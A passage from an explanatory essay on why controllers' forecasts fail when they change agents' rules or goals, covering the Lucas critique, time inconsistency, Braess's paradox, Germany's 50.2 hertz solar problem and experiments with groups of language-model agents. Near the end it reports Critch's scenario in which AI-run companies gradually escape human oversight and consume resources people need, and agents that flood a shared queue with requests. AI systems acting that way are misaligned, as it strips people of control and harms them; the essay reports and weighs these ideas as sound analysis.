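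The contractors would face the same trade-off if they had agreed to change their plans only with three days' notice. After the announcement on day 5, the fitter would keep putting up parcel shelves at the back until day 8, and the programmer would spend days 7 and 8 on the old layout. The designer could draw the cold store in the meantime. From day 9 the electrician would wire the front half while the fitter took the new shelves down. The fitter would then need the lift until day 13, and the electrician would need it until day 15. The contractors would break only one promise, the electrician's to the tester, but they would scrap 6 days of work instead of 1 and open three days late instead of one. A freeze like this makes most sense when changes are frequent and small, because many of them cancel out before it ends. With a single large change like this one, waiting only adds to the wasted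 work and the delay.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Delay matters because agents keep acting on the old goal or constraint, and some actions are hard to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) builds a theory around this problem for language-model agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. It sorts actions into four classes. Actions in the first class, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Those in the second can be reversed exactly. For example, an agent can delete a file it created. Those in the third can't be undone, but the agent can compensate for them, as when it sends a correction to an earlier email. Those in the fourth, such as a settled payment, are irreversible.

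From these definitions, Zhai and colleagues prove that an agent whose past actions conflict with a new objective has to compensate for them, and can't fully meet the objective if one of those actions is irreversible. Better planning doesn't change this. The proof is very short because the definitions almost contain the conclusion, but it implies in practice that anyone who wants adaptable agents should look at what the agents do early on and put off the irreversible steps.

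Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back the agent should go. The agent finds its earliest action that conflicts with the new objective and can't be exactly reversed. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and replans the rest. This takes the least work if going back further always takes more work.

In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, agents that followed the rule discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for agents that started again. Another copy of the model rated the results almost equally, giving 3.1 out of 5 to agents that followed the rule and 3.2 to those that started again. The test's design partly explains the saving, because each change arrived just after the first action it conflicted with. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, agents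 that followed the rule scored 2.1, no better than agents that ignored the change and worse than those that started again, which scored 2.5.

The depot example supports the main claim. On day 5, the only finished work that conflicted with the cold store was a drawing, which the designer could throw away, so adapting took little effort. By day 8, adapting would have meant taking down shelves.

The rollback rule works less well there, because it assumes one agent doing one thing after another. Suppose the designer had sent the drawing of the back half to the fire authority on day 2 and now had to send a correction. The rule would undo everything done since day 2, including three days of shelving and three of programming in the front half that nobody needs to change. When several agents work side by side, it makes more sense to follow the dependencies and undo only the work that relied on the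 drawing.

Promises are also hard to place in the four classes. On day 5 the fitter can correct the promise to the electrician with a phone call. By the morning of day 9, the electrician has packed up at the bakery and driven to the depot, so the same call comes too late to prevent a wasted day. How reversible an action is can therefore depend on what other agents have since done because of it, and a controller outside the system may have no way of knowing that.

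## Why do the controller's forecasts fail once the rules change?

The firm in the depot example could predict how the cold store would affect its schedule because it could see each contractor's plan. Most controllers have only a record of what agents did. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such a record can't show how agents will behave under a new policy, because they were responding to the old one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

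Lucas was attacking the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models describe the economy's next state with an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy and e is a random shock. The numbers in θ come from past data and describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, a forecaster varies x and keeps θ fixed, much as the controller in the leader-follower model varied the signal and relied on A and B staying the same. But θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the policy to be. If λ stands for the rule that generates the policy, then θ is really θ(λ). A forecaster who changes λ but not θ is calculating the response of people who still expect the old policy.

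### A household and a one-off £1,000

Suppose a household has had several permanent pay rises and has increased its spending by nearly the full amount each time. The government now sends it a one-off payment of £1,000. A forecaster relying on the old data would predict that the household will spend about £1,000. But the household knows that the payment won't come again. If it wants to spread the money evenly over all future years and can earn 5 per cent interest, it spends about £48 now and saves £952, then spends the £48 of interest every year after that. The forecast for the first year is about 21 times what the household spends.

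In a sense the household behaved as it always had. It spends what it can afford to keep spending, which is an extra £1,000 a year after a £1,000 pay rise and an extra £48 a year after a £1,000 gift. The old data couldn't show this because they contained no gifts.

The forecast can also be too low. Suppose the household's pay rises have often faded, so it has learned to spend a third of any rise at first and more only if the rise lasts. The government then promises it an extra £1,000 every year, and the household believes the promise. A forecast based on the old data would put the extra spending in the first year at £333, but the household spends the whole £1,000 straight away.

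Lucas found a similar problem in forecasts of how firms respond to an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new machinery. Suppose a firm that pays 14 per cent interest buys a £100 machine that loses 15 per cent of its value each year. Without a credit, owning the machine for a year costs the firm £29. A permanent credit of 10 per cent cuts the price to £90, but it also lowers the machine's value next year, because buyers can then get new ones at a discount too. The year's cost falls only to £26.10. If the credit will end next year, the firm still buys at £90, but the machine will be worth £85 a year later, so the year's cost falls to £17.60. The temporary credit saves the firm about four times as much as the permanent one.

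The forecasts that Lucas criticised treated every investment tax credit as permanent. He calculated that a credit that was usually unavailable for five years and then available for one would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as those forecasts implied, though the figure would probably be smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust. Forecasters who rely on the old data therefore overestimate the effect of a temporary gift and underestimate the effect of a temporary credit, so they can't correct both errors by scaling every estimate down.

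Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating the equations and adjusting for recent errors, which works while people's behaviour drifts slowly. Accurate short-term forecasts give little reason to trust the same model's prediction for a policy nobody has tried. A controller also can't count on having a few quarters before behaviour changes, since people who hear that a tax is temporary can adjust their spending at once.

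The critique allows some forecasts. If the controller announces a clear rule and agents understand it, a forecaster can work out what they will expect and may be able to estimate θ(λ) from earlier periods with different rules. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". A series of unexplained decisions doesn't allow such forecasts, because the forecaster doesn't know how people will interpret them.

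### When agents expect the controller to change its mind

Agents also respond to unannounced changes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a controller free to choose the best action at every moment can do worse than one bound to a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. Suppose 400 households would each gain £20,000 from living there safely, but would lose £50,000 each in floods without a levee. A levee costs £10 million, or £25,000 per household. Once the houses are there, the government should build the levee, because it costs half as much as the damage it prevents. The households know this, so they build their houses. Each gains £20,000 at a public cost of £25,000, for a total loss of £2 million. If the government could commit to never building the levee, nobody would move there and nothing would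 be lost.

The government decides about the levee after the households have settled, and by then it has no reason to consider how their expectations of its decision influenced where they settled. This order of events causes the problem even though nobody in the example makes a mistake or lacks information. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In Kydland and Prescott's general model, choosing the best action at each moment gives the best overall result only if expected future policy doesn't affect what agents do now, or if that effect makes no difference to the outcome. The problem arises even if agents can only partly predict the controller.

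The contractors at the depot might learn to do the same. If the firm often redesigned buildings halfway through, the fitter would have good reason to start on the shelves as late as possible. The firm would then record that the fitter was slow, but not that its own redesigns were the cause.

Updating the controller's model after each rule change does not solve the problem if the controller always assumes that the agents' latest response is their final one. Kydland and Prescott simulated this with an investment tax credit. The simulated government estimated how firms invest, calculated the best policy on the assumption that they would go on investing in the same way, and estimated again after their behaviour changed. The policy usually settled down, but a simple fixed rule could outperform it, typically by a wide margin. In one case the economy improved for two rounds and then got worse, until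 it was further from the government's targets than if the government had never varied the credit. In another the policy never settled, and the fluctuations grew with each round.

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple enough for everyone to notice when they are broken and that change slowly except in emergencies. For instance, they suggest that new tax and monetary rules take effect after a two-year delay. The delay has the same drawback as the frozen periods that manufacturers use, because the controller can't quickly abandon a bad rule.

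Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that both papers claimed too much. They say the papers helped persuade economists for about two decades that control theory had nothing to offer economic policy. Opinion shifted after 1993, when the economist John Taylor published a rule under which a central bank adjusts its interest rate in response to inflation and output. Taylor's rule uses feedback, but people can also learn it and plan around it. The objection seems right about Kydland and Prescott's broader claims, and their own simulations support it, because the rules that beat the constantly updated policy were also feedback rules. Their argument does rule out a controller who decides afresh each time and expects agents not to anticipate the decision.

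### Knowledge that never reaches the controller

Even a controller who keeps its promises must know enough about the agents to predict what they will do. Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central authority can have all the knowledge it needs to plan an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include which machines stand partly idle and which steamers are about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know these things, and their knowledge may be out of date tomorrow.

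Hayek argued that local knowledge can't all be sent to the centre as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter for a decision. A dispatcher's figures might show ten vans free at noon, but not that one is blocked in by a skip and another has a driver who knows a back way into the hospital. Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. An experienced driver may sense that a street is about to clog up without being able to explain how they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later called this tacit knowledge.

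Hayek also argues that large totals stay steady because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, and not because individual details cancel out. A controller who changes a constraint may block the adjustments that kept the totals steady. For example, the firm's deliveries may arrive on time every month because drivers quietly swap parcels when one of them is late. If the firm bans swaps to simplify its records, deliveries will be delayed, and it could not have predicted this from its monthly figures.

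One reply from defenders of central planning came in the 1930s, when the economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. The board would then need to see only shortages and surpluses, not their causes. This partly answers the claim that a planner must gather all the local knowledge, but it relies on correcting prices after the fact rather than forecasting the right ones.

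Lange later added that a computer could solve the planners' equations almost instantly. That answers earlier critics who had said there were too many equations to solve, but not Hayek. In his 1945 essay, Hayek argued that the calculation would be a problem of pure logic if somebody had all the data, but that nobody could have them.

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, more recent defenders of planning, argue that computer networks can also collect the data from workplaces as conditions change. Their argument has become stronger with time, since a dispatcher can now follow every van by satellite and much of what was once local knowledge is available at the centre within seconds. It works less well for knowledge that nobody has recorded or that agents would rather hide, such as how much faster a driver could work. Sensors also can't measure what agents will do under a rule that hasn't been tried,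 so the Lucas critique would still apply to a controller with perfect data about the present.

Hayek's solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users cut back, though hardly any know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. A controller who taxes tin can use the same mechanism and predict with some confidence that people will use less of it. Predicting who will cut back, and what they will use instead, still requires the knowledge that Hayek says the centre lacks.

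### Modelling aims instead of habits

One reply to Lucas is to build the forecast from what agents want and what they believe about policy, rather than from their past habits. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper on Kydland and Prescott's 2004 award describes how the critique created a demand for such models. In the household example, this kind of model gives the right answer of £48 without any data on one-off payments.

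The forecast still depends on its assumptions, though. A household behind on its rent might spend most of the £1,000 in a week, and one that expected more payments to follow would also spend more than £48. Chatelain and Ralf deny that modelling people's aims resolves the critique. Even if they are wrong, this approach replaces a doubtful assumption about habits with assumptions about aims and beliefs, which are harder to check because nobody can observe them directly.

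People's aims can also change in response to the policy. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a new fuel tax. Drivers buy less fuel because it costs more, which an ordinary model can capture. But the tax might also lead them to expect hard times and save more, or to care more about the environment. Or their anger at the government might spread from person to person until they organise a boycott. A model that treats their aims as fixed can handle the change in expectations, but it misses the new concern for the environment and can miss the boycott.

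This matters especially for a controller who changes the agents' objectives. If the agents are programs that maximise a payoff the controller has written, the controller knows the new objective exactly and can work out the best responses, as in the game with two vans and two roads. But a human driver told that medicine comes first still wants to finish on time and avoid the hospital car park, and the controller can't tell from the order how the driver will weigh these aims.

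### Changes too small to alter anyone's expectations

Another reply is to keep interventions so small that agents see no reason to change how they decide. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) models an economy in which monetary policy occasionally switches between low and high growth of the money supply. People can't see which policy is in force, so they infer it from what the central bank does. A model fitted to old data can predict an intervention's direct effect. The intervention may have a further effect if it convinces people that the policy has switched. The paper calls an intervention modest if its direct effect stays well within two standard deviations of the usual variation.

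A small change that persists can shift people's expectations more than a large one that is soon reversed. Suppose a motorway toll varies from month to month around £2, with a standard deviation of 50p. Drivers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the city has secretly switched to an average of £3, which would lead many of them to buy a rail pass. If they update their beliefs by the laws of probability, one month at £3.50 raises their suspicion to 36 per cent, but two months at £2 bring it back to 1 per cent. Starting from the same 1 per cent, six months at £2.75 raise it to 80 per cent, though none of those months would look unusual on its own.

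In Leeper and Zha's model, too, a small change that persists is more likely to upset the forecast than a large one that soon passes. Their test can detect this because it measures the accumulated effect of a series of actions. When they applied it to the United States, they found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) routinely considered were modest, yet large enough to make a useful difference.

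*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) studies forecasts that treat a new path for interest rates as a series of surprises. These forecasts are most credible when the period is short and the changes are moderate, because people who see a large, lasting shift in one direction infer that the policy itself has changed. The alternative is to assume that the central bank announces the whole path in advance. People's expectations are then consistent with the policy from the start, but the forecaster usually needs evidence about several kinds of policy shock.

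Whether a policy change is announced or comes as a surprise can affect which policy is recommended. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, asked what interest rates the Federal Reserve should have planned at the start of 2006, given the data it had then. When they assumed that each move came as a surprise, both of their main methods recommended much tighter policy than the actual one. But this would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they consider hard to believe. When they assumed an announcement, the method that allowed for uncertainty in its estimates recommended a moderate rise followed by cuts, and the method that treated its estimates as exact reversed its earlier recommendation.

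Small interventions answer the Lucas critique when a controller wants to adjust a system without changing how it works, but they offer little when the controller wants agents to adopt a new goal. A dispatcher's order to put medicine first fails if the drivers think it is a passing fluctuation. The dispatcher therefore needs to change the drivers' expectations, which a small intervention avoids doing.

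### Simulating agents that adapt

A controller could test a new rule on artificial agents that change their behaviour in response to it. The best-known attempt, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), simulated a tax system. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agents gathered materials, traded them and built houses in a small simulated world. They had different levels of skill, and each was rewarded for earning a high after-tax income with little work. A planner program set the tax rates at the start of each simulated year and shared the revenue equally among the agents.

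The agents learned to do well under the current taxes, while the planner learned which taxes gave the best result for society once the agents had adapted. Training is unstable if both start learning at once, because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the costs of work and then the taxes, and began with taxes that were almost random. By the time the planner started to learn, the agents had experience with a wide range of tax rates.

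In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision, the planner found the same taxes as a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In one four-agent version of the richer world, its taxes beat the Saez formula by 8 per cent on total welfare and by 12 per cent on a measure that combined equality with productivity. The planner achieved this even though the agents had learned to arrange their income to pay less tax. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt to every policy.

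This is true inside the simulation, but it would hold in real economies only if the artificial agents adapted as people do, which the reported experiments don't test. The simulated worlds contained four or ten agents, all of which learned to pursue their own reward rationally. The simulation doesn't include people who misunderstand a tax form or work less because they resent a new tax. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to any actual economy.

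The forecasts may also fail because the simulated agents had practised under many tax rates before the planner chose one, whereas people meet a new tax for the first time. In *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?* (Shi, 2022), simulated households faced a sudden acceleration in the money supply and changed their behaviour only after many periods, doing badly in the meantime. Households adapted faster if they experimented more or had already lived through a similar change. A simulation with well-practised agents may therefore predict where behaviour ends up but miss a long transition in which people do badly.

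Castañeda and Guerrero extend the approach by letting the government adapt too. In their model, officials learn how much public money they can divert without getting caught, and the government moves funds away from areas with scandals. Policies that accounted for this learning reduced corruption more, on average, than policies that ignored it, but this effect was estimated with the same model that produced the policies.

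*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a later framework, makes a more cautious claim than the AI Economist, saying only that it "helps mitigate" the critique. It generalises the two-level design so that the outer level can do other jobs besides setting policy, such as adjusting hidden features of the agents until the simulation matches real data. This is a step towards more realistic agents, but it brings back part of the original problem. If the data all come from a time of lasting pay rises, a simulated household that spends everything it receives will match them just as well as one that plans ahead, yet the two will respond very differently to a one-off £1,000.

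A controller whose agents are programs can forecast better, because it can run them under the new rule before applying it. The delivery firm could give the order about medicine to copies of its vans' routing software and look for jams around the hospital. It would still have to guess how customers and other drivers would react, and repeated runs might settle into different traffic patterns.

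## Why can the same change lead to different collective outcomes?

Even if the controller avoids the Lucas critique by learning exactly what every agent wants, it can still get the collective outcome wrong if it considers the agents one at a time. Sometimes a complete list of their objectives doesn't determine what they will do together.

### A new road that slows everyone down

*Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*, a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2012), gives an example in which 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same end, through either A or B. The route through A is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the route through B is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A narrow road takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and a wide road always takes 45 minutes.

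If 2,000 drivers take each route, the journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, because the other narrow road is just as busy.

The city now opens a free link from A to B that takes no time to cross. This removes a constraint, since drivers can now use both narrow roads in one trip, but it doesn't change their objectives. The first driver to try the link takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide road. Every driver therefore does best by taking both narrow roads, whatever the others do, and the journey now takes 4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes. The Heidelberg University page *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a driver who goes back to one of the old routes needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody goes back.

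The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this effect in 1968. A controller who could assign routes could still make the link useful by sending 500 drivers across it and splitting the rest evenly, which would cut the average journey slightly, to 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the others would want to use the link too.

Whether the link helps or harms depends on how many people are driving:

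| Drivers | Journey without the link | Journey with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4,000 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 6,000 | 75 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 9,000 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

A city that tested the link during the school holidays, with 2,000 drivers on the road, would conclude that it shortens everyone's journey by 15 minutes, but the link would lengthen journeys by 15 minutes in term time, when more people drive.

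Real examples are harder to interpret. Traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. This fits Braess's model, but some people may have stopped driving, whereas the number of drivers in the model is fixed.

A controller with the right numbers could have forecast everything in the table, because drivers have only one equilibrium in each case. The controller would be wrong to judge the link by its benefit to a single driver.

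### Several equilibria, or none that the agents reach

Other systems have more than one equilibrium. Suppose 50 van drivers swap traffic tips over the radio and can use either of two channels. Each wants to be on the channel that the others use, and channel 2 has slightly better reception. Having everyone on channel 1 is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by moving alone to a silent channel, and so is having everyone on channel 2. A controller that knew these preferences perfectly could list both outcomes, but it would also need to know which channel the drivers use now to predict which one will occur. It might be able to choose the outcome by paying enough drivers to switch.

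Agents may also never settle. For example, suppose a driver parks illegally on one of two streets each day, and a warden patrols one of them. The driver picks the street that the warden didn't patrol yesterday, and the warden patrols the street where the driver parked yesterday. If both start on the first street, the driver moves to the second, the warden follows a day later, the driver moves back, and the warden follows again, so the pattern repeats every four days. The game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random, but they never reach it.

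This cycle is easy to forecast once noticed. But Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed in 2002 that learning can be chaotic even in a version of rock-paper-scissors with two players. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so even a forecaster who measured the players' habits almost perfectly would eventually fail to predict their behaviour.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such cases are rare. They generated two-player games with many possible moves and random payoffs, then simulated players who learned from experience which moves earned high payoffs. Over a large range of settings, the players' strategies never settled down and changed in effectively random ways. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the work to larger groups and finds that complicated behaviour becomes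 more likely as players are added. Players whose interests tended to clash cycled or behaved chaotically, while those whose interests tended to coincide could settle, but at any of many different points.

Most real situations don't have random payoffs, and some payoff structures guarantee that agents settle. Robert Rosenthal found one in 1973 that covers Braess's drivers. Each road can be given a total, which is its travel time with one driver on it, plus its time with two, and so on up to the number actually using it. Whenever one driver switches to a quicker route, the sum of these totals over all the roads falls by exactly the time that driver saves. The sum can't fall for ever, so the drivers eventually stop switching and are then at an equilibrium.

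Finding an equilibrium can also be very slow. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) notes that for some complicated games, the time algorithms need typically grows exponentially with the game's size. This weakens the case for using equilibria as forecasts, since agents that can't find an equilibrium have no particular reason to end up at one.

Even if equilibria are hard to compute in general, they can be easy to compute in a particular game, as in Braess's. A controller who knows how the agents learn can also simulate them without finding an equilibrium. Even when chaos makes day-by-day forecasts unreliable, averages may still be predictable. The warden, for example, catches the driver on half the days, exactly as often as in equilibrium. But a game can also be unpredictable when its equilibria are easy to compute, like the one with two vans and a toll of 2.

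### When every agent reacts at once

Rosenthal's result depends on the drivers switching one at a time. If they all react to the same signal at once, the group can overshoot even when each driver makes a sensible choice.

Germany accidentally built this problem into its electricity grid. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, according to Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. This makes sense for a single rooftop, because a high frequency means there is too much power. The rules were harmless at first because Germany had little solar power.

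By 2011 Germany had a great deal of solar capacity. The German economics ministry explains in *Grid-related ancillary services* that if the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz in sunny weather, solar plants with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts would shut down abruptly, while the European grid's reserves could make up for at most 3 gigawatts. If a surplus of 1 gigawatt had pushed the frequency to that limit, the shutdown would have turned it into a shortage of 8 gigawatts.

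*Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, put the German capacity set to disconnect at about 14 gigawatts. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem*, a 2011 presentation by the German grid-technology forum FNN, gives about 9 gigawatts for the 315,000 units above 10 kilowatts that needed new settings. The lower figure may leave out small rooftop systems.

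ENTSO-E saw a severe risk only in rare accidents, because the frequency rarely reaches 50.2 hertz in normal operation. On 4 November 2006 the continental grid split into three parts, and in one of them the frequency passed that level. Wind farms there switched off and on again outside the operators' control, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E judged that with the solar capacity of 2012, the same accident would have ended in a total blackout.

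Every solar panel behaved as predicted, following a known rule exactly, but the number of panels had changed. Similarly, the number of drivers determines whether Braess's link does any harm.

The remedy was to make the agents less alike. An ordinance of July 2012 required existing plants to switch off at different frequencies, as the municipal utility Stadtwerke Flensburg told its customers. FNN had also considered having plants cut their output gradually. If 9 gigawatts of panels had cut-off points spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, a rise to 50.3 hertz would switch off only about 0.7 gigawatts.

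Changing a simple rule took years because it had to be changed in hundreds of thousands of separate devices. Germany had retrofitted about 200,000 installations by August 2014, according to pv magazine, which blamed delays on the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers involved. The ministry also found a similar problem at low frequencies, since plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. A later study by Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart found that some plants still had possibly critical settings after two retrofit programmes. Clean Energy Wire reports that new inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, have had to reduce their output in stages across Europe since 2018.

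Household appliances could cause the same problem. Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems*, consider fridges that run earlier or later to help balance the grid. If each fridge responds to the grid's frequency without allowing for the others doing the same, together they can destabilise the grid.

Agents that run the same language model can make the same choices even when no rule requires it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model came online together to write a computer game. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a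 second, a reasonable tactic for one agent that stops working when all of them use it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the underlying model, so agents that share all three tend to do the same thing. Suppose a controller issues a new instruction and each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of misreading it. If their mistakes are independent, about three will get it wrong, and the others can usually cover for them. If the agents think alike, there may instead be a 10 per cent chance that all 30 get it wrong together, which gives the same average number of mistakes but leaves no agent to cover for the others.

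These striking examples don't show how often such failures happen. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and won't all run on its own model, Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation, but the examples include no human groups for comparison.

### Groups that stay where someone pushed them

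If the city closed Braess's link, the journey would go back to 65 minutes, because the drivers have only one equilibrium without the link. A group with several stable states may not return to its earlier state when a change is reversed. For example, the 50 van drivers might all move to channel 1 during a week of repairs to channel 2 and stay there afterwards. This dependence of a system's present state on its history is called hysteresis.

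*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as cats or dogs and renewable energy or fossil fuels. In the main experiments, each group had 50 agents running the same model. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

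Let m be the number of agents supporting the first opinion, A, minus the number supporting the second, B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. De Marzo and colleagues found that for almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent picks A follows the curve

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias, which is positive if they lean towards A. The group is in balance when the agents' choices reproduce the majority that they see, which happens when

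m = tanh(β(m + h)).

The same equation describes magnets, where β is the tendency of the atoms to line up with one another and h is an outside magnetic field.

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks A 69 per cent of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided will normally end up almost unanimous for A. But the equation has another stable solution at m = −0.87, where about 47 of the 50 agents support B. An agent that sees this majority picks B 94 per cent of the time, which keeps the majority at about 47. The tipping point between the two stable solutions is at m = −0.43. If more than about 36 agents support B at the start, the group will tend to stay with B, and if fewer do, it will drift to A.

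The group can get stuck like this only if its bias is weak enough. De Marzo and colleagues give the limit as

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2, this comes to 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. At that limit an agent that sees an even split picks A nearly three times in four, so a group can remain stuck on an opinion that each of its members, asked under neutral conditions, would usually reject. With a stronger bias, the group returns to A from any starting point. If β is 1 or less, the agents don't follow one another closely enough to get stuck at all.

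By this test, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could trap groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the theory on 20 pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 per cent of members holding the opinion they were biased against. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

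They then took a group of 50 Gemma agents that leaned towards classifying people by gender self-identification and added 35 agents that always supported classification by biological sex. The group's majority switched, and it stayed switched after the 35 left. On renewable energy, where the agents' bias was too strong for an opposing majority to last by itself, even 225 agents with fixed positions changed the majority only while they were present.

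Undoing such a change can be much easier than causing it. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the equation implies that it takes about 20 fixed agents to push a group of 50 from A to B. If they are removed, the group stays at B, but adding three fixed agents for A then brings it back, because the group is biased towards A. If withdrawing a bad intervention doesn't reverse its effects, a controller should therefore consider a small push the other way before concluding that the damage is permanent.

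The experiment's percentages may not carry over to agents doing real work. The agents chose between two labels and saw only how many others had chosen each, not their arguments. Their choices had no consequences, whereas a van that follows the others into a traffic jam gets evidence of its mistake. The experiment also left out memory, which could help agents stick to their own view or entrench a wrong majority. The models answered with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and rewording the prompt could move an opinion pair from one side of the limit to the other. The mechanism may still apply, since it needs only agents that strongly follow a majority and have a weak preference of their own.

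### When changing the members changes nothing

In all these cases, a small difference in numbers, timing or history changes the collective outcome. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) worries about the opposite problem, in which a controller changes the agents but the collective outcome stays the same.

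Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that recovers from disturbances and doesn't depend on which agent does what. His simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and it doesn't matter much who they are. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go elsewhere than by persuading that person to leave the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds that such a process should be explained by roles and market structure, not by what particular firms do.

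In Braess's traffic jam, replacing any driver with another who wants to get home quickly leaves the journey at 80 minutes. Changing drivers' objectives one by one doesn't help much. If 100 public-spirited drivers avoid the new link by taking the old route through A, they take 85 minutes each and save everyone else one minute. To get the rest back to 65 minutes, 1,500 drivers would have to avoid the link, split evenly between the old routes, and their own journeys would still take 77.5 minutes. Closing the link cuts the journey to 65 minutes for all 4,000 drivers.

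Critch's main concern is competition between companies that use AI. In one story, companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. They trade increasingly with one another, people lose the ability to oversee them, and the companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. The outcome is the same in versions where engineers are automated before managers, or where banks keep pace instead of dropping out. The competitive pressure acts as a feedback loop, since any company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Critch concludes that making individual AI systems safe may not be enough, and recommends also reducing the pressure and creating ways for the companies to cooperate.

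Critics replied that the stories depend on the individual systems failing after all. They argued that a program running a company would not choose to let its shareholders starve if it really served them. It could warn the board, and if every company was heading for an outcome that none of them wanted, the programs would have good reason to negotiate a way out. One critic added that people already compete in markets, and most of what they produce is things people want.

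Critch answered that the harm would come from many small concessions. A board that meets regularly with its program to check the program's decisions finds that this slows the company, so it tells the program to check in less often. The program may warn against this and then comply. Every board would prefer that all boards stop making these concessions, but none can safely stop alone, and they fail to reach an agreement.

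This explains how obedient programs could take part in a bad outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely. That depends on how much business a company would lose by keeping its checks, and Critch gives no estimate. If it would lose 1 per cent of its customers, most boards could keep the checks, and changing the objectives of individual companies would work. If it would lose nearly all of them, a careful company would soon go out of business and a less careful one would take its place.

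## Can a controller steer by watching and correcting instead of forecasting?

The dispatcher could use feedback to find the right toll for two vans without knowing their payoffs, provided the vans reacted one at a time and settled between toll changes. Game theorists have recently worked out how little a controller needs to know about the agents, mostly for cases where the controller can pay them.

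### Paying two hunters to change their habits

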